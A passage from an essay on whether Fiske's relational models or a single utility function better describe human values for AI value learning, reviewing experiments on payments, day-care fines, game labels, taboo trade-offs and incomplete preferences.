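Among the Americans, an offer of 50 cents lowered expected help by 2.5 points, a Cohen's d of 0.90. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and 0.8 counts as large. Imada and colleagues put the original effect at 0.68, so the main reversal was larger in the replication.

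Two other claims failed. Larger gifts raised expected help (d = 0.43), though much less than more cash did (d = 1.25). People also responded to a gift with a stated price as they did to other gifts, not as they did to cash (d = 0.37). Even with the small gift without a stated price, expected help was a point lower than with no payment, which is not what the two-market theory predicts.

The British participants did not show the reversal. They expected slightly more help for 50 cents than for nothing (d = 0.11). Imada and colleagues suggest that people who see all the offers compare the amounts, or guess what the researchers hope to find. In the usual method of value learning, people also see two options side by side and say which is better, so the data might never reveal the offence that a single offer would cause.

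All of these ratings are guesses about what other people would do. *Effort for Payment*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the study by Imada and colleagues as the only replication, with a mixed outcome. They repeated only the survey, so the two experiments on real effort have no recorded replication. Imada and colleagues also describe a similar experiment in which Liu and others offered people cash, soap, or soap with a price tag for answering a questionnaire. More cash made people more willing to take part but didn't raise their effort, and more soap lowered their effort.

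Some evidence on real effort goes against the idea that small payments backfire. DellaVigna and Pope (2019), in *Stability of Experimental Results*, return to a task they had used in 2015 to test many incentives. In the earlier round, online workers did more when paid one cent per thousand points than when they received no performance pay. A 40-cent bonus given as a gift ranked near the bottom. A defender of the relational view can reply that people who do online tasks for money are in market pricing from the start, so an extra cent doesn't change the mode. That is plausible, but then the theory predicts a drop in effort only where someone has first established that people were in another mode.

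The effect of a gift may also fade. *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* describes field experiments with library data-entry workers and door-to-door fundraisers. Workers who received a gift put in considerably more effort than the others for the first few hours, but no more after that. A three-minute experiment can only show the early effect.

A reward can also belong to more than one mode. *Motivating effort* (2012) reports that extra course credit made participants think of both communal sharing and market pricing, and that they worked harder for it than for an equivalent amount of cash. Fiske's theory allows for such mixtures, unlike Heyman and Ariely's choice between two markets.

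### What a payment tells people

A payment or penalty can weaken people's other reasons for acting, which economists call motivation crowding-out. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain this effect without assuming that people switch modes. In their models, people draw conclusions from incentives. A worker offered a bonus for a job may infer that the job is unpleasant or that her employer doubts her ability. A reward can also damage a helper's image, because onlookers can no longer tell whether she helped out of kindness or for the money.

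The image explanation fits the American sofa ratings well. A helper paid 50 cents loses most of the credit for being kind and gains almost nothing, while 5 dollars is enough to make up for the lost credit. The explanation even fits the low rating of the small gift, since a chocolate bar is also a reward, though a less mercenary one. In this explanation, the helper's wants stay the same, including her wish to look kind, and only other people's beliefs about her change.

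The preference reading has some support too. The Americans surveyed by Imada and colleagues expected a helper to feel more joy when the reward was a gift than when it was cash (d = 0.28). But a helper could feel less joy with cash because she enjoys the work less, looks less generous, or thinks the offer was rude. The researchers did not ask what the helper owed or what the person with the sofa had a right to expect, so the surveys don't test the norm reading directly.

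### Fines for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. At the beginning of week 5, six randomly selected centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about $380. These centres dropped the fine without explanation at the beginning of week 17. The other four never had one.

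The published counts give these averages per centre per week:

| Period | Late pick-ups, six centres with the fine | Late pick-ups, four other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, last weeks of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The comparison between the first and last periods comes close to the ideal experiment. Parents paid nothing for being late in weeks 1–4 or weeks 17–20, yet they were late more than twice as often in the later weeks. A rule that assigns a fixed value to being late for free would not predict this increase.

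Gneezy and Rustichini show, however, that the parents' preferences could have stayed the same. The contract didn't specify a penalty for coming late. Suppose being late is worth 15 shekels to a father, and he thinks one more late pick-up has a 1% chance of getting his child excluded, which would cost him 2,000 shekels. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. Then the centre announces a fine of 10 shekels. He concludes that a fine is the worst that will happen, and since 10 is less than 15, he comes late. After the fine ends, he still doesn't expect anything worse, so he keeps coming late.

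In Gneezy and Rustichini's formal version of this story, parents don't know whether the owner is severe enough to exclude a child or can only charge a fine. By charging the fine, she reveals that she is the mild type. They also mention another possibility in which what the parents want doesn't change. If one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent adds almost nothing to the teacher's burden. Once several parents come late, the others have less reason to hurry.

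Gneezy and Rustichini also propose an explanation based on social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who stayed late as generous and felt that they shouldn't exploit her patience. Once there was a fine, they may have seen the extra child care as a service with a price and bought as much as they wanted. In Fiske's terms, they would have switched from something like communal sharing to market pricing. But this explanation implies that the old restraint should have returned when the fine was removed, and it didn't. To account for this, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and that their data can't refute either type of explanation.

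An experiment cited as independent support paid participants 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. One group got no further payment, and three other groups got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group that got 0.1 shekels did worse than all the others, including the group without extra pay. A change of mode would produce this dip, although a tiny reward might also have suggested that the answers hardly mattered.

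The timing in Haifa slightly favours the belief reading. The six centres averaged 6.5 late pick-ups in the first week of the fine and 20.2 by the fifth. If reading the notice had switched parents straight to market pricing, lateness should have jumped sooner. The gradual rise is consistent with parents testing what they could get away with, but they may also have learned from one another that coming late had become acceptable, so the timing doesn't rule out a change of norm.

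The weekly totals don't show which parents changed. With about 34 children per centre, roughly 5% of pick-ups were late before the fine and 11% after it ended. Many parents may have come late slightly more often, or a few may have started coming late most days. Those few might always have wanted to stay longer at work, in which case the result shows little about how the other parents saw the relationship.

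A fine in France had the opposite effect. From January 2013, the town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, fined parents who came late to any of its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, a drop of almost 40%. The town introduced the fine at every centre at once, so there is no comparison group.

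The French fine differed from the Israeli one in several ways. The town consulted parents before introducing it and explained that lateness burdened staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. On the norm reading, the consultation and explanation kept punctuality a matter of respect. On the belief reading, the threat of exclusion kept parents from treating the fine as the worst outcome. Charging more for longer delays might have been enough on its own to deter lateness. Parents in Asnières were also late much less often before the fine, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, so the norm may already have been stronger there.

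Online survey respondents who imagined themselves as the Haifa parents didn't show the effect either. They said they would be late less often under a fine, and as often as before once it ended. The fine did little to weaken their social reasons for being on time. Their answers may not match what parents do when work is unfinished at four in the afternoon, so the survey doesn't refute the field result. But the most famous example of a fine backfiring comes from only six centres, which is too little evidence to expect fines to backfire in general.

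### The name of a game

In experiments reported in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others, but kept the stakes the same. About two thirds of the American students cooperated under the first name and about one third under the second. The name also made a difference among Israeli trainee pilots. People who knew the players had picked them as likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these predictions were of little use.

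A simple version of the game shows how a name could have this effect. Two players each have 10 dollars, which they can keep or send to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever they send. Each player ends up with 20 dollars if both send and 10 if both keep. If only one sends, the sender ends up with nothing and the other has 30.

Suppose a player would feel guilty about keeping her money if the other person sent his, and this guilt is as bad for her as losing 15 dollars. If she thinks he will send with probability p, sending is worth 20p to her. Keeping is worth 15p + 10(1 − p), because she gets 30 − 15 = 15 if he sends and 10 if he doesn't. Sending is better when p is above two thirds. If the name "Community Game" raises her estimate of p from 60% to 70%, she switches from keeping to sending, even though her wants, including her dislike of guilt, haven't changed.

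A sudden change in choice doesn't prove that the mode has changed, because a small change in belief can have the same result. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary how much the other player's choice matters. Tore Ellingsen and his co-authors did this in 2012 with games called the Community Game and the Stock Market Game. Players again cooperated more under the community label, but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players chose her own move, or when the players moved one after the other.

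This is hard to explain if the label makes people want to cooperate, because the player in the example would then feel more guilt, and the label should affect her even after she has seen the other player's move. It is easier to explain if the label mainly helps people guess what others will do. Ellingsen and his co-authors conclude that such labels work through beliefs rather than preferences.

The result also counts against a simple norm reading, on which "Community" brings in a rule that every player should share. Someone who accepts Fiske's theory could answer that a mode needs two people who both use it, so a partner who makes no choice isn't really in the relationship. And once a player has seen the other's move, she has better evidence of his mode than the name of the game. That answer works less well for the player who moves first, since she has only the label to go on. But it does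 show that both readings involve beliefs about the other person. Fiske's account includes beliefs about which mode that person is using, and a label may mostly change those beliefs.

It is also unclear which modes the labels evoke. "Community" suggests communal sharing, but a player in the Wall Street Game who takes 30 dollars and leaves the other player with nothing isn't obviously using market pricing. That behavior seems to fit Fiske's asocial category better.

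### The same act in different relationships

A removal man does nothing wrong if he refuses to carry a sofa for free, but a brother who refuses may well be doing something wrong. Studies of moral judgement vary the relationship directly, and Simpson, Laham and Fiske reported in 2016 that how wrong people judged an act to be depended partly on the relationship between the people involved.

Brian Earp and his co-authors published a larger test in 2021. In the first of two preregistered studies, 423 Americans rated how much relationships such as those between siblings, housemates or romantic partners should serve four functions: care, hierarchy, reciprocity and mating. In the second, 1,320 other Americans judged how wrong particular acts were in particular relationships. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgements better than genetic relatedness, closeness or mutual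 dependence did.

This experiment supports the norm reading better than any other so far. The judges had nothing to gain or lose, so changes in what they wanted for themselves can't explain the pattern. Beliefs about consequences could explain part of it. Ignoring a child's cry for help usually does more harm than ignoring a housemate's, and people may assume that harm even when the act is described in the same way. Researchers could test this by stating the harm and the alternatives in full. If people still judged the brother and the removal man differently, a difference in duties would be the natural explanation.

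These predictions derive one moral judgement (how wrong an act is) from another (what people in the relationship should do for each other). This shows that the two judgements are consistent with each other across different groups of people, which a learner needs to apply one group's norms to new cases, but it doesn't show why people hold those norms. Both studies compare different relationships, but people also switch modes within a single relationship, as when a woman sells her neighbour a lamp and then carries his sofa for free.

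The four functions also differ from Fiske's four modes. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) list them as care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. They say they built their model mainly on work by Daphne Bugental and by Clark and Mills, and they name Fiske as a further source. Care resembles communal sharing, and hierarchy resembles authority ranking. But the model has a single transactional function, whereas Fiske separates equality matching from market pricing, and he has no mode for mating. The model's success is evidence that relationships shape moral judgement, but not that there are exactly four modes.

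### How much of this supports four modes

Context clearly affects people's choices and moral judgements. Renaming a game changes how many people cooperate, and people judge the same act more harshly in some relationships than in others. Small payments reduce how much help people expect in some experimental designs but not in others. The best experiments on game names favour the explanation that the name changes what players believe others will do. No study has clearly separated the possible explanations for the effects of payments and fines. The most natural explanation for the differences in moral judgement is that people apply different norms to different relationships.

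Almost none of the incentive research distinguishes Fiske's theory from a simpler one with only two kinds of relationship, one with prices and one without. Heyman and Ariely grouped three modes into one category before collecting data. The studies of fines and game labels also compare something like a market with a non-market setting. Studies of moral judgement include hierarchy, but experiments on switching have hardly tested authority ranking or equality matching.

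A new version of the sofa survey could test equality matching. The man could offer to help his neighbour move something next month, or to help her twice. In Heyman and Ariely's social market, neither offer should make much difference, because people help as much as they can anyway. In equality matching, one favour in return restores the balance, while a second leaves her in his debt. She should therefore prefer one return favour to none, but should not prefer two to one. Researchers could also test for a sudden drop more strictly by offering 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents. The existing survey has no offers between zero and 50 cents, so researchers can't use it to tell a sudden drop from a steep slope.

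The samples are also narrow. They consist of American students, American and British online participants, Israeli parents and trainee pilots, parents in a Paris suburb and Swedish players. The cross-cultural work behind Fiske's theory covered how people organise their relationships and which acquaintances they confuse, but did not test whether a payment, a fine or a label changes their choices. In a village where land has no price and kin share most of their possessions, an offer of 50 cents might be much more insulting than in Berkeley, or people might not see it as a wage at all.

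## Whether all values fit on one scale

Fiske counts expected utility calculations as market pricing. This suggests an argument against utility functions in general:

1. A utility function puts every option on one scale, so it implies exchange rates between all goods.
2. Relating to people through exchange rates is market pricing.
3. In the other three modes, people reject this kind of exchange.
4. So a utility function describes people as if market pricing were their only mode.

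If the argument works, better data won't help a learner that fits a single function, because the function has the wrong form.

### Utilities and prices

The first premise is nearly right, but a utility function doesn't have to put a price on everything. Suppose an evening with a friend adds 6 points to a woman's utility, and every 10 dollars adds 1. She would then give up the evening for anything over 60 dollars. Now suppose the friendship itself is worth 50 points, and money matters less and less to her as she gets more, so that no sum adds more than 10 points. No amount of money would then buy the friendship, but she would still accept a small risk to it for money. If a job pays a sum worth 5 points and has a 4% chance of ending the friendship, the expected loss is 2 points, so she takes the job.

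The second premise relies on the analogy between modes and measurement scales. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly states that maximising utility requires a ratio scale, the scale of market pricing. To choose the best of several options, a person only needs to know their order. If the options are gambles, she needs an interval scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides. She never needs to know that one outcome is twice as good as another. If the scale determined the mode, choosing the best option would count as authority ranking, and maximising expected utility would count as equality matching.

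Someone defending the premise could reply that the ratios are between goods, such as 60 dollars per evening, so utility doesn't need a true zero. But an observer can calculate such a rate from a person's choices even if she doesn't use it in her relationships. Suppose a mother misses a shift that pays 90 dollars to stay with her feverish son. An economist could infer that the evening was worth at least 90 dollars to her, but her son doesn't owe her that money. In market pricing, people use the rate themselves to decide what they owe each other.

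Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, make a similar distinction. They accept that people constantly make implicit trade-offs, since time spent on one thing is lost to another, but they argue that people avoid making many of them explicit. They also deny that implicit trade-offs show that people maximise utility. They are right, because the implied rates may be inconsistent. If the mother gives up 90 dollars for her son one evening and refuses to give up 40 on another evening just like it, no fixed rate fits both choices. Only evidence about people's choices can show how consistent the rates are.

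### Taboo trade-offs

The case for the third premise is stronger. Fiske and Tetlock define a taboo trade-off as an explicit comparison or transaction that violates deeply held intuitions about the integrity, or even sanctity, of a relationship and the values that derive from it. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that some comparisons diminish the thing compared. For example, most people would think a man had failed as a husband merely by working out how much extra salary would make up for losing his wife.

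Fiske and Tetlock predict that people will accept only comparisons that make sense in the mode they are using. Suppose four people take turns driving each other to work. A fifth person wants to join, but she offers to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth because her Mercedes is quiet and comfortable. The others would have to decide whether a ride in her car is worth 8/5 of a ride in theirs. The offer seems selfish and strange in a car pool, even though people weigh comfort against cost whenever they buy a car.

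Fiske and Tetlock expect comparisons between modes to cause more offence than comparisons within one, especially when the modes are far apart. They order the modes from communal sharing through authority ranking and equality matching to market pricing, and they expect people to object most to buying or selling what belongs to communal sharing. Selling a kidney moves it three steps, from communal sharing to market pricing. Swapping an eye for a kidney is a move of two steps, and letting a patient's social rank affect her place on a transplant list is a move of one.

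Moves in the other direction should cause less offence. Americans can buy a birthday present but shouldn't sell one they receive. Among the Moose, mourners may buy a sheep or goat as a funeral offering. The people who conduct the funeral may eat or breed the animal but must not sell it. Fiske and Tetlock note that the order varies somewhat between cultures and offer these predictions as hypotheses to test.

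One of their fieldwork examples closely resembles the sofa case. In much of rural Burkina Faso, neighbours will thresh a man's grain in return for food or beer, and his help when they need it. They would take an offer of wages as an insult, although they work for wages when they migrate.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested how Americans react to such trades. For their first experiment they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 12 consistent libertarians, 30 conservatives, 34 liberals and 14 socialists. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo, including organs, votes and adoption rights. The researchers combined ratings of anger, cruelty and the wish to punish into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7. It averaged 2.68 for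 the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. The supposedly taboo purchases hardly bothered the libertarians, while even the ordinary ones bothered socialists more than anyone else. So even people at the same university can disagree about what money may buy.

Tetlock and colleagues also predicted that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off would make people want to reaffirm their values, which they call moral cleansing. They asked the students whether they would volunteer to oppose a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals who answered before reading about the trades averaged 4.35 on a 7-point scale, while those who answered afterwards averaged 5.68. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that reading about such trades may instead have made people think that supporters of these markets were more powerful than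 they had realised.

In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. The researchers also varied what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

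When a director had to choose between a boy and money, thinking for a long time raised average outrage from 3.23 to 4.48. When he had to choose between two boys, thinking for a long time lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18. Outrage was lowest, at 1.51, when the director quickly chose to save Johnny over the money, but it rose to about 3.4 when he hesitated before saving him.

This pattern fits the idea that the comparison itself is an offence, but it doesn't show that the readers had no common scale for lives and money. If the director finds the choice hard, he probably thinks the options are close in value, which suggests that he doesn't value the boy's life much above a million dollars. Readers who put a very high but finite value on a child's life could be angry with him for that reason alone.

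Adding money can make a deal less attractive. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes an experiment on a proposed deal over Iran's nuclear programme. Some participants read a version in which the United States would also pay Iran 40 billion dollars. Those who considered the programme sacred supported this version less and reacted to it more angrily. A function that simply adds up the deal's benefits would predict the opposite, just as it would wrongly predict that offering people 50 cents makes them more willing to help with a sofa.

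### Changing the description

People's reactions also depend on how someone describes a trade. McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, ran four studies using written scenarios. In the first, many participants said a man should not sell a pen at any price if the offer crossed relational boundaries. In the second, people set lower prices when the other party was a close family friend, whether they were buying or selling.

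In the third study, people considered a roommate's request. They found it more confusing when it was framed as a market transaction than as an exchange of equal favours, but they were no less willing to accept it. They were most willing when the wording disguised the market terms. The fourth study was about Bill Clinton, who had let major campaign donors spend a night in the White House. Describing this as a favour returned between friends did not calm people who already hated him.

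In *The Price of Friendship*, Johar argues that scenarios like these make norms more prominent than they are in real life. A scenario leaves out most of what people would normally notice, so participants may answer according to the one norm it suggests. In a real sale, a buyer might wonder why a friend is selling his watch, guess that he needs money, and offer more than she would offer a stranger. Johar accepts that the effect exists and asks when it matters. She points out that people often sell sentimental objects on eBay. This shows that some people will sell such things, but eBay has no record of the objects that owners refused to list, and many of its sales are to strangers.

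A comparison of organisations shows a similar effect. In *From the Commercial to the Communal*, McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012) asked 32 students to rate ways of attracting members, either for a church or for a credit union, with higher ratings meaning more acceptable. Rebranding was rated 5.53 for the credit union but only 3.47 for the church, while free child care was rated about the same for both (5.67 and 5.82). In later experiments, McGraw and colleagues found that a communal justification worked best when people weren't paying close attention to the organisation's motives, or when the product met a need. When people noticed an attempt to persuade them, communal justifications worked less well and market justifications worked better.

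The third premise becomes weaker still if people accept the same trade under another description. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that they often do, once someone presents the trade as routine or tragic. For example, the hospital director could say that the million dollars would pay for equipment that saves other children. The choice is then between lives, and thinking about it for a long time seems responsible.

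Higher stakes may have the same effect as a new description. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) points out that most research on sacred values has used low-stakes settings, and argues that people must defer less to these values as the stakes rise, because nobody can pay an unlimited amount for every sacred cause. So the third premise holds for many explicit exchanges when they are described in ways that people find offensive, but it doesn't show that people in the other three modes never trade one good for another.

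### Four reasons for not naming a price

Suppose Nora's employer offers her a job in a distant city, with a raise. If she takes it, she will see her sister a few times a year instead of every week. When asked how large a raise would make up for this, she doesn't answer. There are at least four possible reasons:

- She refuses to compare. She may have a clear preference about the move, but she thinks that a good sister doesn't put a price on visits.
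- She is unable to compare. She would be happy to answer the question, but she has no ranking of the two options, even after careful thought.
- She gives the visits infinite weight. Any loss of time with her sister outweighs any amount of money, so money matters only when the visits are unaffected.
- She gives the visits a high but finite weight. She would turn down any raise she is likely to get, but a large enough benefit, or a small enough risk to the visits, would change her mind.

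Someone who refuses to compare two things can still have a utility function. Nora's choices could fit one perfectly even if she never tells anyone the exchange rate or thinks about it. The refusal mainly causes trouble for a learner that asks questions, because asking her to choose between her sister and 20,000 dollars may be offensive. *What's bad is easy* notes that some people who don't answer a survey question are refusing, while others find it confusing and might want help. Christiano and colleagues' method drops every pair that people say they can't compare, so it would lose this distinction too.

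The difficulty of a decision can help show whether someone refuses to compare two values or is unable to. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, by Hanselmann and Tanner, reports two experiments in which sacred values could make a decision easier, even when the trade-off provoked negative emotions. Someone who has ruled out selling her child's adoption rights doesn't need to think about the price. If Nora lies awake comparing the job with her sister, she probably hasn't ruled out either one.

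People can spend more when they refuse to weigh love against money. McGraw, Davis and colleagues, in *The price of not putting a price on love*, studied people buying things for weddings and funerals. Buyers chose more expensive items over cheaper ones they found equally appealing, searched less for lower prices, and were less willing to negotiate. A learner that saw only the purchases might infer that a widow cares a great deal about having an expensive coffin, when she only wanted to avoid haggling over her husband's funeral.

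Infinite weight is the clearest problem for a utility function. *The price of not putting a price on love* describes it in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution, since no amount of the secular good can substitute for the sacred one. If Nora gave the visits infinite weight, she would turn down a million dollars to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a single visit. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires some gamble with a tiny chance of the loss to be as good as keeping things as they are.

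Few people behave this way. Parents who say that their child's life is beyond price still drive her to the cinema, although the drive carries a small risk of death. Tetlock and colleagues themselves note that a community may declare a value infinite while its members' choices suggest otherwise. A high but finite weight explains these choices better, and a utility function can easily represent it. It also explains why someone might refuse every offer of money for a friendship but still take a job that puts the friendship at slight risk.

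### Incomplete preferences

Being unable to compare two options raises a different problem, because it violates completeness. The usual argument that people have such gaps is the small-improvement argument. Suppose Nora has no preference between staying near her sister and taking the job with a raise of 20,000 dollars a year. If her employer then increases the raise to 21,000 dollars, she prefers the new offer to the old one but still has no preference between the new offer and staying.

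If she had found staying and the first offer equally good, she should have preferred the offer with the extra 1,000 dollars to staying, because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. So she was not indifferent between staying and the first offer, and since she didn't prefer either one, her preferences are incomplete.

One objection is that Nora has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. A month in the new city might show her that she had preferred to stay all along. This is surely true of some hard choices. But if she already knows what both lives would be like and is still undecided, the only reason to insist that she has a hidden ranking is the assumption that everyone must have one.

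A second objection is that someone with incomplete preferences can lose money. Suppose Nora has accepted the job with the 21,000-dollar raise. She is then allowed to give it up and stay, and she does, since she doesn't prefer the job. Her employer then offers her the job with the 20,000-dollar raise, and she takes it, since she doesn't prefer staying. She now has the same job for 1,000 dollars a year less. Philosophers call this a money pump because someone could repeat the process and take a little more from her each time.

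Nora can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Giving up the job with the larger raise counts as turning it down, so she now refuses the same job with the smaller raise. Every money pump of this kind must end with something worse than what she gave up earlier, so this rule stops all of them. The rule doesn't fill the gap in her preferences. If her employer offered her the 21,000-dollar raise again, she could take it or stay, as before.

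Under this rule, whether Nora may accept the smaller raise depends on what she has already turned down. Some decision theorists would object, because they think only future results should matter to a rational choice. But she has a good reason to remember the earlier offer, since she would lose the 1,000 dollars by forgetting it. The money pump shows that people with incomplete preferences need to keep track of their choices, which is much less demanding than ranking everything.

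A learner can represent a gap like Nora's with several utility functions. Suppose one function values a year of weekly visits at 15,000 dollars and another at 40,000. The learner concludes that she prefers an option only if both functions rank it higher. It predicts that she will stay if the raise is 10,000 dollars and leave if it is 50,000. At 20,000 or 21,000 dollars, the functions rank the options differently, so the learner makes no prediction and can leave the decision to her. A learner with a single function must assign the visits one value, such as 27,500 dollars, and a system acting on that value would turn down both the 20,000 and 21,000 dollar raises on her behalf.

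Incomplete preferences are therefore a reason to doubt that one function can represent everything a person values, but not much of a reason to prefer the relational view. Fiske and Tetlock predict that choices between modes are the hardest, yet they also say that two communal relationships have no common metric, as when a mother must choose between her children. People can also struggle to choose within market pricing. A couple may be unable to decide between a house with a garden and a flat near the station, and lowering the price of the flat by 1,000 dollars may not help.

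## Whether a richer utility function can absorb the relationship

A woman who carries a friend's sofa for free, and resents his offer of 20 dollars, may happily take 20 dollars from a stranger for the same work. A defender of the single-utility view can reply that "carrying a sofa for 20 dollars" leaves out who is paying. Taking money from a friend and taking it from a stranger are different outcomes, so she can consistently dislike the first and like the second.

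Let a be carrying the sofa unpaid and b be carrying it for 20 dollars. With a friend she prefers a, so U(a) > U(b). With a stranger she prefers b, so U(b) > U(a). No function satisfies both. But suppose utility also depends on the relationship, with U(a, friend) = 2, U(b, friend) = 0, U(a, stranger) = 0 and U(b, stranger) = 1. One function now fits all her choices, and she obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as long as they apply to options whose descriptions include the relationship.

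To produce a reversal, the utility function must specify how friendship changes the value of each option relative to the other. Suppose the defender only adds a term V(r) for how much she enjoys dealing with a person, so that her utility is U(o) + V(r). With any given person, V(r) is the same for both options and cancels out, so her preference between paid and unpaid work would be the same for everyone.

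### Utilities that count other people's payoffs

A modest way to enrich outcomes is to count what other people get. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), assume that some people dislike unequal payoffs. If a person gets x and the other person gets y, her utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β, which we can call guilt, measures how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead.

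Suppose she has 100 dollars and can give any part of it to someone who has nothing. If β is 0.3, keeping everything is worth 100 − 30 = 70 to her and an equal split is worth 50, so she keeps it all. If β is 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 40, so she splits it equally. Each dollar she gives away leaves her a dollar poorer but narrows the gap by two, so the threshold for β is 0.5. She never gives more than half, because she would then be poorer and also have less than the other person.

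This formula can explain why a person seems fair in one setting and selfish in another, even though her weights stay the same. Suppose someone offers her 30 of 100 dollars, and both get nothing if she refuses. With an α of 1, accepting is worth 30 − 40 = −10, so she refuses. Now suppose several people compete for the same offer. If she refuses, someone else accepts, leaving her still behind and with no money, so she accepts. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment with five such competitors, in which 71% of players were accepting an offer of zero by the final round. So a change from sharing to hard bargaining doesn't always require a change of mode.

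The simple formula predicts that people who can divide money freely give away nothing or half, but in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt propose that guilt grows faster than the gap between the two shares. For example, if guilt is 0.005 times the square of the gap, keeping all 100 dollars is worth 50, and so is an equal split. Giving away 25 dollars is worth 75 − 12.5 = 62.5, the most of any split, so this person gives a quarter.

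Relationships are harder to accommodate. To describe someone who keeps all 100 dollars when paired with a stranger but splits them with a friend, the original formula needs a β below 0.5 for the stranger and above 0.5 for the friend. Since the money is the same in both cases, the relationship explains the difference in behaviour, which the two weights only record. Fehr and Schmidt say that a person probably cares about inequality differently with a friend in personal matters than with a stranger in business. The experiments they analyse all involved anonymous strangers.

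Even separate weights for every relationship don't explain the sofa example. Suppose the effort costs the woman 5 dollars and the help is worth 30 dollars to her friend. If she works unpaid, she ends up at −5 and he ends up at 30. If he pays her 20 dollars, she ends up at 15 and he ends up at 10, so she is richer and they are closer to equal. Under the formula, the paid job is worth 15 − 5β to her, which is more than 10 for any permitted β, while the unpaid job is worth −5 − 35α, which is never more than −5. The formula therefore predicts that she prefers to be paid, whoever asks for her help.

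Other economists have added intentions to the utility function. In Matthew Rabin's model, people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. But Rabin measures kindness by the payoffs an action gives the other person, so an offer of 20 dollars would count as kinder than no offer. A utility function can represent the woman's resentment only if the outcome includes something other than payoffs.

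### Including the choice itself

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party wants the most comfortable chair. If the host leads her to it, she sits down happily, but if she is free to choose, she leaves it for someone else. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is who ends up in which chair, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how they got there. He thinks maximisation can accommodate such preferences if theorists formulate it appropriately.

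This supports the defender, since for the woman with the sofa, the comprehensive outcome includes her friend's offer and what accepting it would imply about their friendship. But Sen also points out that people often have to choose before they have finished judging. Nora might accept the distant job only because her employer's deadline has arrived. A longer description of the job doesn't help then, because her choice doesn't yet reflect a ranking.

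A defender who keeps adding details to the utility function ends up assigning utility to whole histories, which include everything anyone has done so far. Such a function can fit any behaviour, as can the function that records past choices. It can represent loyalty, promises and grudges, as well as the choices of a person who throws dice to decide.

### Which differences count

Suppose a polite guest takes a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Offered the two apples, he takes the small one, leaving the big one for someone else. His choices seem to violate transitivity. The apparent violation disappears if "a big apple" and "a big apple when the only alternative is a smaller one" are treated as different outcomes, because he likes the first but finds the second rude.

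But the same redescription can make anyone's choices satisfy transitivity, even those of a man who keeps choosing in circles because he is confused. We only have to describe each fruit differently for every set of alternatives. The axiom therefore rules out no choices unless we limit how options can be redescribed.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness counts as such a difference, but whether the woman carries the sofa on a Tuesday or a Wednesday normally doesn't. Her friendship with the man who asks seems to be a good reason for a different preference, so Broome's rule would probably allow the defender to include the relationship in the outcome.

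Broome used this argument against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. He argued that if only some differences justify a preference, coherence depends on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything that matters to the person. It concludes that Broome's argument doesn't undermine moderate Humeanism, because the theory doesn't address whether that description is legitimate.

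Neither position gives a value learner a ready-made description. If it follows Broome, it has to identify which differences are good reasons, which is much of what it is trying to learn. If it follows the reply, it has to identify what matters to the person before it applies the theory. The relational view does specify what to look for first: who belongs to the group, who outranks whom, who owes a turn, and what price people have agreed on.

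### Duties as outcomes

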